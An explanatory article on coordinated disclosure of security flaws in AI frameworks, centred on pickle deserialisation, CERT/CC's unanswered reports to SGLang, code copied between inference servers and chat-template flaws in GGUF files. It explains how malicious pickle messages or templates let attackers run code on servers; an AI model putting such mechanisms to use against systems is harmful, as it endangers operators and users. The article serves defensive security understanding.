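# Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities in AI frameworks

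## What is coordinated disclosure, and what is an AI framework?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing it once a fix exists or a deadline passes. AI frameworks are software that developers use to train, load, serve and connect AI models, such as PyTorch, vLLM and LangChain. Most are open source, so anyone may read, copy and build on the code. The person who finds a flaw usually has no contract with the project and may never have spoken to the people who run it.

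*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone break an explicit or implicit security policy. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Including implicit policies matters because many AI developers have never written down what their software should withstand.

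Disclosure starts in private because publishing a flaw at once gives it to attackers before users have any way to close it. But if the researcher never discloses it, users are left with a risk they do not know about, and somebody else may find the same flaw.

### From discovery to installed fix

Five parties can take part in coordinated disclosure. The researcher finds and reports the flaw. The maintainers, whom security guidance usually calls the vendor or supplier, control the code and can accept a fix. A coordinator passes reports between the researcher and the maintainers. A CVE numbering authority (CNA) gives the flaw its public number, and downstream users run the framework or build it into their own products. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud company may maintain a framework and also run it for customers.

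A disclosure begins when a researcher finds a flaw, by reading code or running tests, and writes down enough for someone else to reproduce it. Downstream users are already exposed at this point, but nobody has told them. The researcher then sends the maintainers a private report. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies advise suppliers to publish reporting instructions and to acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also advise keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or leak them. According to a footnote, expectations vary for open-source maintainers, who include most of the people who maintain AI frameworks.

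The researcher can turn to a coordinator if the maintainers do not answer or the flaw affects several projects. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* adds disputes and inexperience as reasons.

In the next step, validation, the maintainers reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and rank it against their other work. A coordinator that has received the report does its own check. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time, and it can test a flaw independently when the researcher and maintainers disagree.

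Once someone has confirmed the flaw, a CNA reserves a CVE identifier for it so that every later advisory can use the same number. Many suppliers are CNAs for their own products. If a project has no CNA of its own, the researcher or the maintainers ask another CNA whose scope covers the flaw. MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the CVE programme's secretariat, runs a "CNA of last resort" for its part of the system.

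The maintainers meanwhile write the fix, and the researcher may test it before release. During this period, called the embargo, everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it private. Maintainers sometimes give the patch early to companies that ship the framework inside their own products, and a coordinator helps to find and warn these companies. CISA and its partners point out that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, and that a long embargo does not stop an attacker from finding the flaw independently.

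On the agreed day, the maintainers, the researcher and any coordinator publish their advisories together. The CNA publishes the CVE record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. Some maintainers publish no advisory and issue a "silent fix", a new version whose release notes do not mention the flaw. Fewer users install such a version because they see no reason to hurry.

In the last step, downstream users have to install the fix or pass it on. This can be awkward with AI systems because, as CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes, a system may depend on one particular version of a library or on a third party's model. CERT/CC calls its outline of the process "very idealized", and cases do stall at every step. If a vendor does not reply, CERT/CC plans to publish anyway, by default 45 days after it first tried to contact the vendor.

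### What a CVE identifier and a severity score mean

A CVE identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. It lets people in different organisations know that they are talking about the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require the published record to name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, describe the flaw, give its type or cause where the CNA can determine it, and link to at least one public source. The rules recommend, but do not require, that the CNA also list the versions that contain a fix.

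A vulnerability can have a CVE identifier even if no fix exists or the maintainers disagree with the assignment. CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not there is a fix. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier. A CNA that cannot decide whether to assign an identifier should assign one. Records can carry a "disputed" tag if there is disagreement afterwards.

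Two of the rules are directly relevant to AI. First, a CNA may not base its decision solely on a product's use of machine learning. Second, general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, so a malicious model that a stranger uploads to a public site would not normally receive an identifier. A framework could receive one, however, if its developers promised that it would load such models safely and it failed to do so.

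The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In the current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The published number is nearly always the "base" score, which covers only characteristics of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. A vulnerable server on the open internet therefore gets the same base score as one on an isolated machine, though it is at much greater risk. CVSS has further metrics for local conditions and for threats that change over time, but users have to fill in the local ones themselves.

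*Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". It also states that when a vendor publishes no details about a flaw, NVD analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own score where the CNA had already supplied one, and that it would leave lower-priority records without immediate analysis. If a framework's maintainers are also its CNA, the only available score may therefore be their own.

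### The layers of AI software

An application that uses an AI model usually depends on several pieces of software from different groups. The software falls roughly into five layers, and outsiders can get material into each layer in a different way.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | What may come from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training libraries | Build, train and save models | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Saved models and datasets |
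| Model-file formats | Store a trained model for reuse | Pickle, SafeTensors, GGUF | The file itself |
| Inference servers | Load a model and answer requests to it | vLLM, SGLang | Requests, and messages between the server's own processes |
| Orchestration and agent tools | Connect models to documents, programs and other models | LangChain | Documents, web pages and the model's own output |
| Model hubs | Host models for others to download | Hugging Face | Uploads by strangers |

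A small team might pick a model on Hugging Face, load it with PyTorch, serve it through vLLM and use LangChain to connect it to the company's documents. The team wrote none of this software but has to deal with a flaw in any layer, and may not know which project to report it to.

### Pickle, the flaw that keeps coming back

To save a model, a program has to turn objects in memory into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Loading the model reverses the process and is called deserialisation. Python, the main language of machine learning, comes with a module called pickle that does both.

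*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why loading a pickle file is dangerous. The file is in effect a small program, which an interpreter inside Python runs when a user loads it. Most of its instructions build ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but a few import a function by name and call it with arguments that also come from the file. Library authors have good reason to use these instructions, because rebuilding a complicated object may require a particular function. But plain pickle sets almost no limit on which function the file may name, so an attacker can write a file that runs commands on the victim's computer as it loads, before anyone uses the model.

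Security researchers have publicised the danger of pickle since 2011. Machine-learning projects adopted it anyway because it was already available and could store nearly any Python object with no extra work. Many developers use pickle without having chosen it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) points out that PyTorch's usual save function produces a pickle-based file, and lists other common formats that are open to code injection, including joblib and dill.

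Safer formats store data without instructions. Hugging Face released SafeTensors in September 2022. It holds only the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and has passed independent security audits. GGUF followed in August 2023, designed mainly to load language models quickly. PyTorch's developers kept pickle but restricted it with a "weights-only" loader, which accepts a short list of approved functions and refuses the rest. They introduced the loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6, about two years later.

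The restriction blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% held at least one model the restricted loader would reject. Some library maintainers responded by switching the protection off. Flair, a text analysis library, does so to load its own models, and its users then have to rely on scanners that look for suspicious content. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models.

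Estimates of how common pickle is depend on which models are counted. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams identified pickle files differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that new projects are moving away from pickle while many older models that use it remain in use. The newer group includes models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and its most popular model has 7.2 million downloads a month.

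A framework's defaults matter a great deal because few users add their own checks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models to more than 5,000 code repositories that refer to them. Developers frequently loaded the models without verifying their source, and tended either to trust the framework's defaults or to turn off its safeguards.

Safer model file formats solve only part of the problem. Inference servers and training systems often split their work among several processes or machines, and some of them send pickled objects back and forth. An attacker who can reach such a connection can send a message that does what a malicious file would do, without any user downloading anything. SafeTensors doesn't prevent this because it wasn't designed for general messages. The reports about the inference server SGLang also centre on unsafe unpickling.

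Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust, so the blame usually falls on the program that ignored the warning. Similarly, under the CVE rules, if a feature can be used safely, each product known to use it unsafely must get its own identifier. The old habit of unpickling untrusted data can therefore be recorded as a long series of separate flaws, and whoever reports them has to persuade different maintainers each time.

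### What differs from conventional software

Ordinary software has insecure file formats and unresponsive maintainers as well. But CERT/CC finds that expectations in the AI community are unusually varied, and that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean there. Three differences raise questions that the usual procedure does not settle:

- Models can carry code. If a framework runs code that someone hid in a model, does the fault lie with the framework, with the hub that hosted the file, or with the user who chose to load it?
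- Research code moves quickly into production. Who has to answer a report when the maintainers wrote a tool for experiments on a private network and companies now run it on the internet?
- Projects copy components from one another. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE identifier, but who looks for the copies, and who warns the people maintaining them before the flaw becomes public?

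## What happened when researchers reported flaws in SGLang?

SGLang is an open-source inference server that runs language models and can also generate images and video. The non-profit LMSYS hosts the project. In April 2026 The Hacker News reported that 26,100 users had starred it on GitHub and that others had copied its code more than 5,500 times. Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC published five vulnerability notes covering 14 flaws in SGLang, and got no answer from the maintainers on any of them. The first case is the best documented, because the researcher, the coordinator and the people who wrote the fix all left dated accounts.

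### Five weeks without an answer

On 4 February 2026 Igor Stepansky, a researcher at the cloud security company Orca Security, found that SGLang unpickled messages from the network without checking who had sent them. The fault was in a broker, which passes jobs to the part of the server that generates images. The broker accepted connections from any network the machine was on, and the code ignored a setting that should have let operators restrict it. Anyone who could reach the broker could therefore run commands on the server. The same fault was in a second component, which operators use to run a model's encoder (the part that processes inputs such as images) separately from the rest of the server.

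Both flaws score 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but only when the affected feature is switched on. Orca pointed out that a default, text-only installation exposes neither flaw. It did not estimate how many servers were at risk.

Stepansky sent the maintainers a private advisory through GitHub on the day of the discovery and also reported the flaws to CERT/CC. CERT/CC opened case VU#665416 on 9 February and invited the maintainers to join it. The next day it confirmed 26 March as the publication date, 45 days after it opened the case, in line with its default. On 17 February it contacted the maintainers directly and again received no reply.

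The two flaws received the identifiers CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 on 23 February. CERT/CC also told Orca that it planned to ask CISA for help. Orca later listed "outreach to CISA" among the attempts to reach the project, but neither Orca nor CERT/CC has said what, if anything, CISA did in response.

SGLang's developers released two new versions during these weeks, but both still contained the flaws. According to the release history from SGLang (2026), the first came out on 5 February, the day after Stepansky's report, and the second on 23 February.

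### A patch from the coordinator

By 2 March Christopher Cullen, the CERT/CC researcher who handled the report, had written a fix for the maintainers to use. It made two changes:

- The broker would accept connections only from programs on the same machine unless the operator chose otherwise. Orca judged that this was enough to stop remote attacks.
- The broker would use msgpack, a format that holds data without instructions, in place of pickle. To keep older components working, Cullen left pickle as a fallback for any message that the new code could not read as msgpack. An attacker could trigger the fallback on purpose, so this change would have given little protection by itself.

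Orca considered the two changes together a sound temporary fix. A lasting fix would take much more work because SGLang's code unpickled data in more than 20 places, and Orca thought the project would have to do that work itself. An earlier SGLang component had already received a CVE identifier for the same kind of flaw in 2025.

CERT/CC submitted the patch on 3 March through a second private advisory. The maintainers neither replied nor merged it, and CERT/CC could not add it to SGLang's code without them.

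Cullen also found a third flaw, in a script that developers use to replay crash records. The script unpickles whatever file it receives. An attacker would have to plant a malicious file and then get a developer to open it, so this flaw scores lower, at 7.8. It became CVE-2026-3989 on 11 March.

### Publication two weeks early

Orca published its findings on 11 March and CERT/CC published its vulnerability note on 12 March, two weeks before the agreed date. Neither has given a reason. They may have seen no point in waiting, since no maintainer had joined the case and so nobody was asking for more time to finish a fix, but this is a guess.

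On 10 March the security firm Antiproof reported four flaws to the SGLang maintainers, including the broker flaw that Stepansky had found, which Antiproof had discovered independently. Knowing this would also have given Orca or CERT/CC good reason to hurry, since a flaw that two teams have found is harder to keep private. But neither firm's account indicates that Orca or CERT/CC knew, and Antiproof began working with CERT/CC only after it had written to the maintainers.

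The broker code dated from November 2025, and two teams reported the flaw in it within 34 days of each other. An attacker could have found the flaw in the same period, although Orca knew of no attacks when it published. By 10 March, the maintainers were the only people both teams had written to. They could have told Antiproof that a case was already open if anyone had read the reports.

### How the fix arrived

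The first public attempt at a fix came on 19 March, a week after CERT/CC published its note, when a contributor submitted pull request 20904, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026). A pull request is a proposed code change that maintainers can discuss and merge. The contributor cited CERT/CC's case number, so the note's publication evidently prompted the work.

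The first version of the request covered all three flaws. It used SafeUnpickler, a tool already in SGLang's code that checks the functions named in a pickle file against lists of permitted and forbidden functions.

The project's developers had not answered CERT/CC in five weeks, but they answered this contributor within days. One of them, ShangmingCai, whom Orca had named as one of the second component's maintainers, asked whether the extra checks would slow the server down. After zwang86 measured a delay of 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, ShangmingCai approved the change. ShangmingCai added that inference services usually run on guarded private networks, so the problems were "not as severe as depicted in the CVE".

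Another reviewer, kpham-sgl, raised the more serious objection that attackers would keep finding ways around SafeUnpickler's lists, and that extending the lists would become "a game of cat and mouse". The two agreed to use SafeUnpickler only for the crash-replay script and to deal with the network flaws in a later change. They discussed whether to adopt msgpack or to have SGLang sign its internal messages with a secret key, then moved the conversation to the project's Slack. A developer, Fridge003, merged the request on 27 March, one day after the original publication date.

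Pull request 20904 therefore fixed only the least severe of the three flaws. SGLang's developers released version 0.5.10 on 5 April, and two days later CERT/CC revised its note to say that this version addresses all three. The note links to the release and to pull request 20904, but not to whichever change fixed the two critical flaws.

The fixed version came out 25 days after Orca's publication. During that time, anyone could read a detailed technical account of the flaws, including sample attack code. Publication got the repair started, but it also left users exposed while the developers worked.

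After the merge, Cullen thanked the contributors in the public comments on the pull request. Cullen also asked whether someone from SGLang could join CERT/CC's coordination platform, so that future flaws could be fixed before publication. CERT/CC's notes in May and July still record no reply.

### Four more notes

The table below lists all five notes. Its last column relies mainly on vuln.today's *Sglang*, an automated tracker that shows fixes for the March flaws but none for the flaws in the later notes.

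| Note and date (2026) | CVE identifiers | First known report to SGLang | Vendor statement | Fix listed by November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416, 12 March | CVE-2026-3059, 3060, 3989 | 4 February, by Orca | None | Version 0.5.10, 5 April |
| VU#915947, 20 April | CVE-2026-5760 | Date not published | None | None |
| VU#777338, 18 May | CVE-2026-7301, 7302, 7304 | 10 March, by Antiproof | None | None |
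| VU#326070, 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | Date not published | None | None, but replacement of pickle under way |
| VU#281278, 30 July | CVE-2026-15969, 15971, 15974, 15976, 15977, 15978 | Date not published | None | Databases disagree on 15976; none for the others |

The April flaw, which Stuart Beck reported, involved chat templates. A model file can include a chat template, which is short text with embedded instructions for arranging a conversation into the form the model expects. SGLang did not restrict what these instructions could do, so a malicious file in the GGUF format could run code on the server, even though GGUF avoids the dangers of pickle. CERT/CC recommended using a restricted mode that the template software already provides. The Hacker News noted that vLLM's developers had dealt with the same weakness in late 2025. The vLLM flaw scored 6.5 for severity, compared with 9.8 for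 the SGLang flaw.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) covers the other three flaws that Antiproof reported. CERT/CC notified SGLang on 2 April and published on 18 May, 46 days later. This time the maintainers had the full usual period before publication, but they still did not reply.

CERT/CC states that the vulnerable connection in one of these flaws is open to the network by default. According to Antiproof, the code instead accepts only local connections by default, but every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide changes that setting. Another of the flaws needs an option that is off by default, though SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving the models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. ShangmingCai's point about private networks may well hold for large data centres, but a small team that follows the official instructions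 could still expose its server without realising it.

By July, the developers were working on the wider problem. In CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), Cullen wrote that nobody had responded during coordination, but that the maintainers "have made strides" and had begun to replace pickle with msgpack. CERT/CC linked to a public GitHub issue about that work. SGLang still used pickle by default, so CERT/CC advised users to turn it off with a setting in the code.

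Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws that Apoorv Dayal had reported. One let attackers bypass SafeUnpickler because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete, the weakness kpham-sgl had described in March. Another arose because SGLang could fall back to loading model weights with PyTorch's "weights-only" protection switched off. Others could expose a server's access keys or let an outsider copy the model's weights.

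### Developments since August

The developers have continued to fix flaws, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones remain. By 18 November vuln.today listed 39 CVE identifiers for SGLang in 2026, 23 of which had appeared since the start of September. It marked nine of the 23 as having a fix, though three of those fixes were pull requests the maintainers had not yet merged. The tracker's summaries are machine-written, so they are better as leads than as proof.

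Some of its entries suggest that the July problems may not be over. According to an October entry, turning off the pickle setting does not remove the danger, because the new msgpack code can still pass data to pickle. If this is correct, users who followed CERT/CC's July advice may have remained exposed. Another October entry describes a leak of access keys through the server-information page involved in one of Dayal's flaws, and it lists version 0.5.21, released on 1 October, as affected.

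The databases also contradict each other. By late August, Wiz, a cloud security company, listed a fix for CVE-2026-15976, but vuln.today still showed none in November. The maintainers could settle such questions by publishing an advisory that lists the first safe version for each flaw.

The package page for SGLang 0.5.23, released on 30 October, lists Slack, a public issue tracker and an email address for business enquiries, but no contact for security reports. Researchers can report flaws through GitHub's private advisories, as Stepansky could in February, but the maintainers did not answer the two that Orca and CERT/CC used.

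### Possible reasons for the silence

The maintainers have not explained why they did not reply to CERT/CC. Orca noted that different teams maintained the two critical components and warned that fixes might arrive at different times. This division could also have kept the reports from reaching the right people, because a private advisory goes to the project as a whole and someone has to notice it and pass it on.

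Another possibility is that the maintainers read the reports and did not consider them urgent. At least one developer, ShangmingCai, thought the scores exaggerated the danger, but said so after publication and may never have seen the private reports.

The way the project works could also be part of the explanation. SGLang's developers discuss changes on GitHub and in Slack, but CERT/CC asked them to join a separate platform. They responded quickly when the contributor zwang86 submitted finished code in the usual place. However, CERT/CC had also offered finished code, through a private GitHub advisory, and nobody used it. The main differences were that zwang86's request was public and that the flaws were already known.

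Whatever their reason for not replying, SGLang's maintainers were working on fixes. A researcher who hears nothing can look through a project's public issues and recent changes before concluding that nobody is working on a fix. The silence was still bad for SGLang's users, because the maintainers and CERT/CC never agreed on a release date, and all five notes came out before a complete fix was available.

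SGLang's record cannot show how often other AI projects ignore reports. Researchers often turn to a coordinator because a project has not answered, so unanswered reports are probably more common among CERT/CC's cases than in disclosure as a whole. Even for SGLang, the five notes leave out 25 of the 39 identifiers on vuln.today's list. One of these, *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a minor flaw that was public while a pull request to fix it awaited approval. A fair estimate for AI frameworks in general would also have to count the reports that maintainers resolved directly, many of which never reach a coordinator.

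## Who is responsible for fixing a flaw in an AI framework?

Researchers normally report a flaw to a framework's maintainers first, but the maintainers may have copied the faulty code from another project or stopped working on the software. Once they publish a fix, other companies often have to pass it on before it reaches the people who run the framework.

### Copied code

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Like SGLang's broker, the program unpickled network messages without checking who had sent them. The messages travelled through ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version, pyzmq, has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. Oligo then found nearly the same pattern in five other projects and named it ShadowMQ.

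Oligo concluded that the flaw spread because developers copied code from one another. The evidence is clearest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for Max Server. Sarathi-Serve, a research server from Microsoft, started as a modified copy of vLLM, according to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Oligo gives no such evidence of copying for Meta or NVIDIA. It found Meta's flaw first, but the other projects may not have got their code from Meta.

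The six projects' maintainers responded in different ways:

| Project | CVE identifier | What the maintainers did | First safe version, or latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only format, in October 2024 | Fixed |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check, based on a secret key, that messages are genuine, in April 2025 | 0.18.2 |
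| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Declined in May 2025 to repair the old engine that contained the flaw | 0.10.0 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 | 25.6 |
| SGLang | None given by Oligo | Acknowledged Oligo's analysis and made incomplete fixes | Pickle still on by default on 30 July 2026 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given by Oligo | No known fix | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |

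Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* says the maintainers "decided not to fix this issue". The old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the flaw affected only an uncommon way of spreading a model over several machines, and fixing it would have required large changes. The maintainers advised anyone with that setup to keep it on a secure network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version.

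The sources also differ on how serious the flaw was in other frameworks. NVIDIA published its fix on 29 April 2025, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). Under the official description, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, an attacker needs local access to the server, but Oligo cites a critical score of 9.3. MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) limits Modular's flaw to servers with an experimental option switched on. MITRE published that record in November 2025, about five months after the patch, going by Oligo's date, so Modular's users had no public record to look up in the meantime.

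The maintainers of vLLM cannot easily know who has copied their files, but a developer who copies a file knows where it came from, and later developers can learn this from a comment such as "Adapted from vLLM". It is therefore more reasonable to expect SGLang's maintainers to follow vLLM's security advisories than to expect vLLM's maintainers to find every copy. In this case Oligo did the searching for both projects, but SGLang's maintainers fixed only part of the problem, and Orca found more unsafe unpickling in SGLang in February 2026.

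The developers of pyzmq could reach more projects at once, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that they had addressed the issue in their library. But a program can use ZeroMQ without pyzmq's unpickling function. In April 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) recorded a critical flaw in KTransformers, another framework for running language models. KTransformers passed ZeroMQ messages from any network straight to pickle, so a change to the pyzmq function would not have fixed the flaw.

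### The same mistake made separately

Developers can also repeat a mistake without copying anything. Many servers process the chat templates in model files with a library called Jinja, which has a restricted mode for templates from untrusted sources. The developers of llama-cpp-python, a package for running models from Python, did not use that mode, so a malicious GGUF file could run code on the user's machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw, according to Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359*. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) dates the advisory to 13 May 2024 and rates the flaw's severity 9.6. Twenty-three months later, CERT/CC published the SGLang chat-template flaw and recommended the same restricted mode.

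SGLang now appears to have a fix for this flaw, although vuln.today still showed none in November. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the maintainers merged a contributor's change on 29 April 2026 and included it in version 0.5.11. The Wiz page is machine-written but cites a specific pull request. CERT/CC last revised its note two days before the merge, so someone reading it would still think no patch exists.

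The Hacker News grouped a vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-61620, with the flaws in llama-cpp-python and SGLang. According to GCVE, the template in the vLLM case arrives in a request to the server instead of in a model file, and an attacker can use it to overload the server. The other two flaws let an attacker run code, which largely explains their much higher severity scores. vLLM's developers fixed their flaw in version 0.11.0.

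Several people could have warned SGLang's developers after May 2024, but none of them was responsible for doing so. The researcher who reported the llama-cpp-python flaw could have looked for other programs that process templates from GGUF files, and the developers of GGUF or Jinja could have contacted the people who maintained such programs. The public advisory was also unlikely to reach developers of other servers, because security databases match flaws to named packages and could automatically alert only companies that used llama-cpp-python.

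SGLang's developers could also have avoided the mistake by following ordinary web-security practice. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 295 GitHub advisories, includes another template flaw, in the text-processing package spacy-llm. The study found no type of coding weakness specific to language models.

Similar mistakes turn up across many AI projects. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 688 repositories and collected 251 public vulnerabilities from 18 projects. Nine of the flaws, in five projects, came from unsafe unpickling or similar code in model loading. Another 11, in seven projects, let an attacker make the server fetch a web address the attacker chose.

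The team then built a tool, InfraScope, that takes a published flaw and searches other projects for the same behaviour. It used a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a program for adapting models, to find one in a similar program, ms-swift. Both programs loaded a model file from a user-supplied location without a safety check. But ms-swift did so by launching a separate command, so a tool that traces direct function calls could miss the connection.

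In a test on 20 repositories, 24 of InfraScope's 31 reports were correct, but it missed 45 other flaws. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 25 flaws in the same test, but it also raised 39 false alarms and used more than seven times as many tokens. A researcher who publishes a flaw could therefore use such a tool to find other projects to warn, but could not assume that the projects it does not flag are safe.

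### Projects without a settled owner

Some projects have an owner but almost nobody working on them. Microsoft hosts Sarathi-Serve, and the repository includes a security policy. But the project is a research prototype, according to its description, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* recorded only one commit, or saved change, in the year to late October 2026. The commit count does not show whether that change fixed the flaw that Oligo reported. One person had made 19 of the project's 34 commits. If that person has moved on, Microsoft may receive a report but have nobody who knows the code well enough to act on it.

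The owners of other projects have formally stopped work. Ecosyste.ms lists TorchServe, a model server from the PyTorch project, as archived. An archived GitHub repository is read-only, so nobody can submit or merge a fix unless its owners unarchive it. Someone else may publish a repaired copy, but TorchServe's users would have to hear about it and decide whether to trust its author.

A project can have many corporate users and contributors and still have no one responsible for fixing a flaw. According to Oligo, SGLang's GitHub page lists about two dozen adopters, including NVIDIA, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Any of these companies could write a patch, but none has to. Even a finished patch may go unused, as CERT/CC's patch for SGLang did. A foundation that hosts a project may not be able to help either, because it can own the project's name and website without employing the people who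 write the code.

A security policy at least tells a researcher whom to contact. Projects on GitHub usually put it in a file called SECURITY.md. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) examined 711 public discussions about these files and found that 79.5% were requests to add one. This doesn't mean that 79.5% of projects lack a policy, since people have less reason to write about the policy when a project already has one. The study covers open source in general, and there seem to be no comparable figures for AI projects.

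There is better evidence on response times, at least for one kind of AI software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to other programs, and an MCP server is the piece of software that offers such a connection. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, studied 53 publicly known flaws in 45 MCP servers:

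| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fixed as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Answered but did not fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not answer | 3 | 5.7% |

The fixes took 37.3 days on average and changed about 204 lines of code. Four of the 41 fixes did not stop attackers from exploiting the flaw. The flaws without a fix had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

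A well-funded team is not obviously faster, though Shi and colleagues call these responses slow. In 2025, Google Chrome's developers took a median of 44 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research. The comparison is rough, partly because Shi and colleagues counted from the first public report, which left users of these MCP servers exposed to anyone who had read it. Chrome's developers can usually work on a fix in private.

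Maintainers probably answer a smaller share of reports than the MCP figures suggest. Shi and colleagues could count only flaws with a public record, so they missed private reports that maintainers ignored and researchers never published. *SoK* gives a much lower figure for software in general, with maintainers of outside projects fixing only 5 to 26% of the flaws that researchers reported in bulk. Many of those reports may have been minor or wrong, so the true figure for serious flaws in AI frameworks could lie anywhere between that range and the MCP figures.

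### From the model's publisher to the operator

Even when a framework has active maintainers, they control only part of what happens to its users. Suppose a stranger uploads a GGUF file with a malicious chat template to a model hub. A company downloads the file and loads it with a framework that doesn't restrict templates. The company got the framework as part of another firm's software package and runs it on a rented server.

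| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | If honest, publish a clean file and a way to verify it | Stop a stranger from uploading an altered copy |
| Model hub | Scan uploads and remove the file | Recall copies that people have already downloaded |
| Designers of the file format | Publish rules for handling templates safely | Make every framework follow the rules |
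| Framework maintainers | Restrict what templates can do | Make packagers and operators install the new version |
| Packager | Repair its own version and send the update to customers | Change the official version, or reach people who got the framework elsewhere |
| Cloud host | Block outside connections by default and keep customers' systems separate | Usually, change software that a customer has installed |
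| Operator | Install the fix, limit network access and load models only from sources it trusts | Protect anyone else who runs the framework |

The attacker is to blame for an attack, but only the framework's maintainers can remove the flaw from the official version. Other parties, such as the company using the framework and its cloud host, can make an attack less likely or limit the damage. If the company rents a ready-made AI service instead of a bare server, the cloud host, rather than the company, runs the framework and has to install the fix.

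Packagers also decide for themselves how urgent a fix is. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the vLLM template flaw as moderate, because an attacker needs a login or another way to supply a template. If a packager underestimates a flaw, its customers may wait longer for an update that the maintainers have already released.

Developers who build on other people's packages add a further delay. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 language-model projects and found pull requests that dealt with vulnerabilities in only nine. Updates became less frequent about 100 days after a safe version of a package came out. Developers in the other 43 projects did not necessarily ignore known flaws, since they may have updated packages without mentioning security or had nothing to fix.

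### What volunteers owe

People in open source disagree about whether unpaid maintainers have to respond to vulnerability reports at all. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, requires projects that want its Best Practices badge to respond within 14 days. The argument for requiring a response is that users of a popular project depend on it and often cannot judge its security themselves.

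The developer Thomas Depierre argued the opposite in a 2022 essay, *I am not a supplier*. Companies call open-source projects part of their "supply chain", but a supplier has a contract and gets paid, while most maintainers give their code away without any promise that it works. Nick Wellnhofer, then the volunteer maintainer of the widely used library libxml2, acted on a similar view in 2025. Security reports took up hours every week, so Wellnhofer stopped keeping them private and began treating them like any other bug report.

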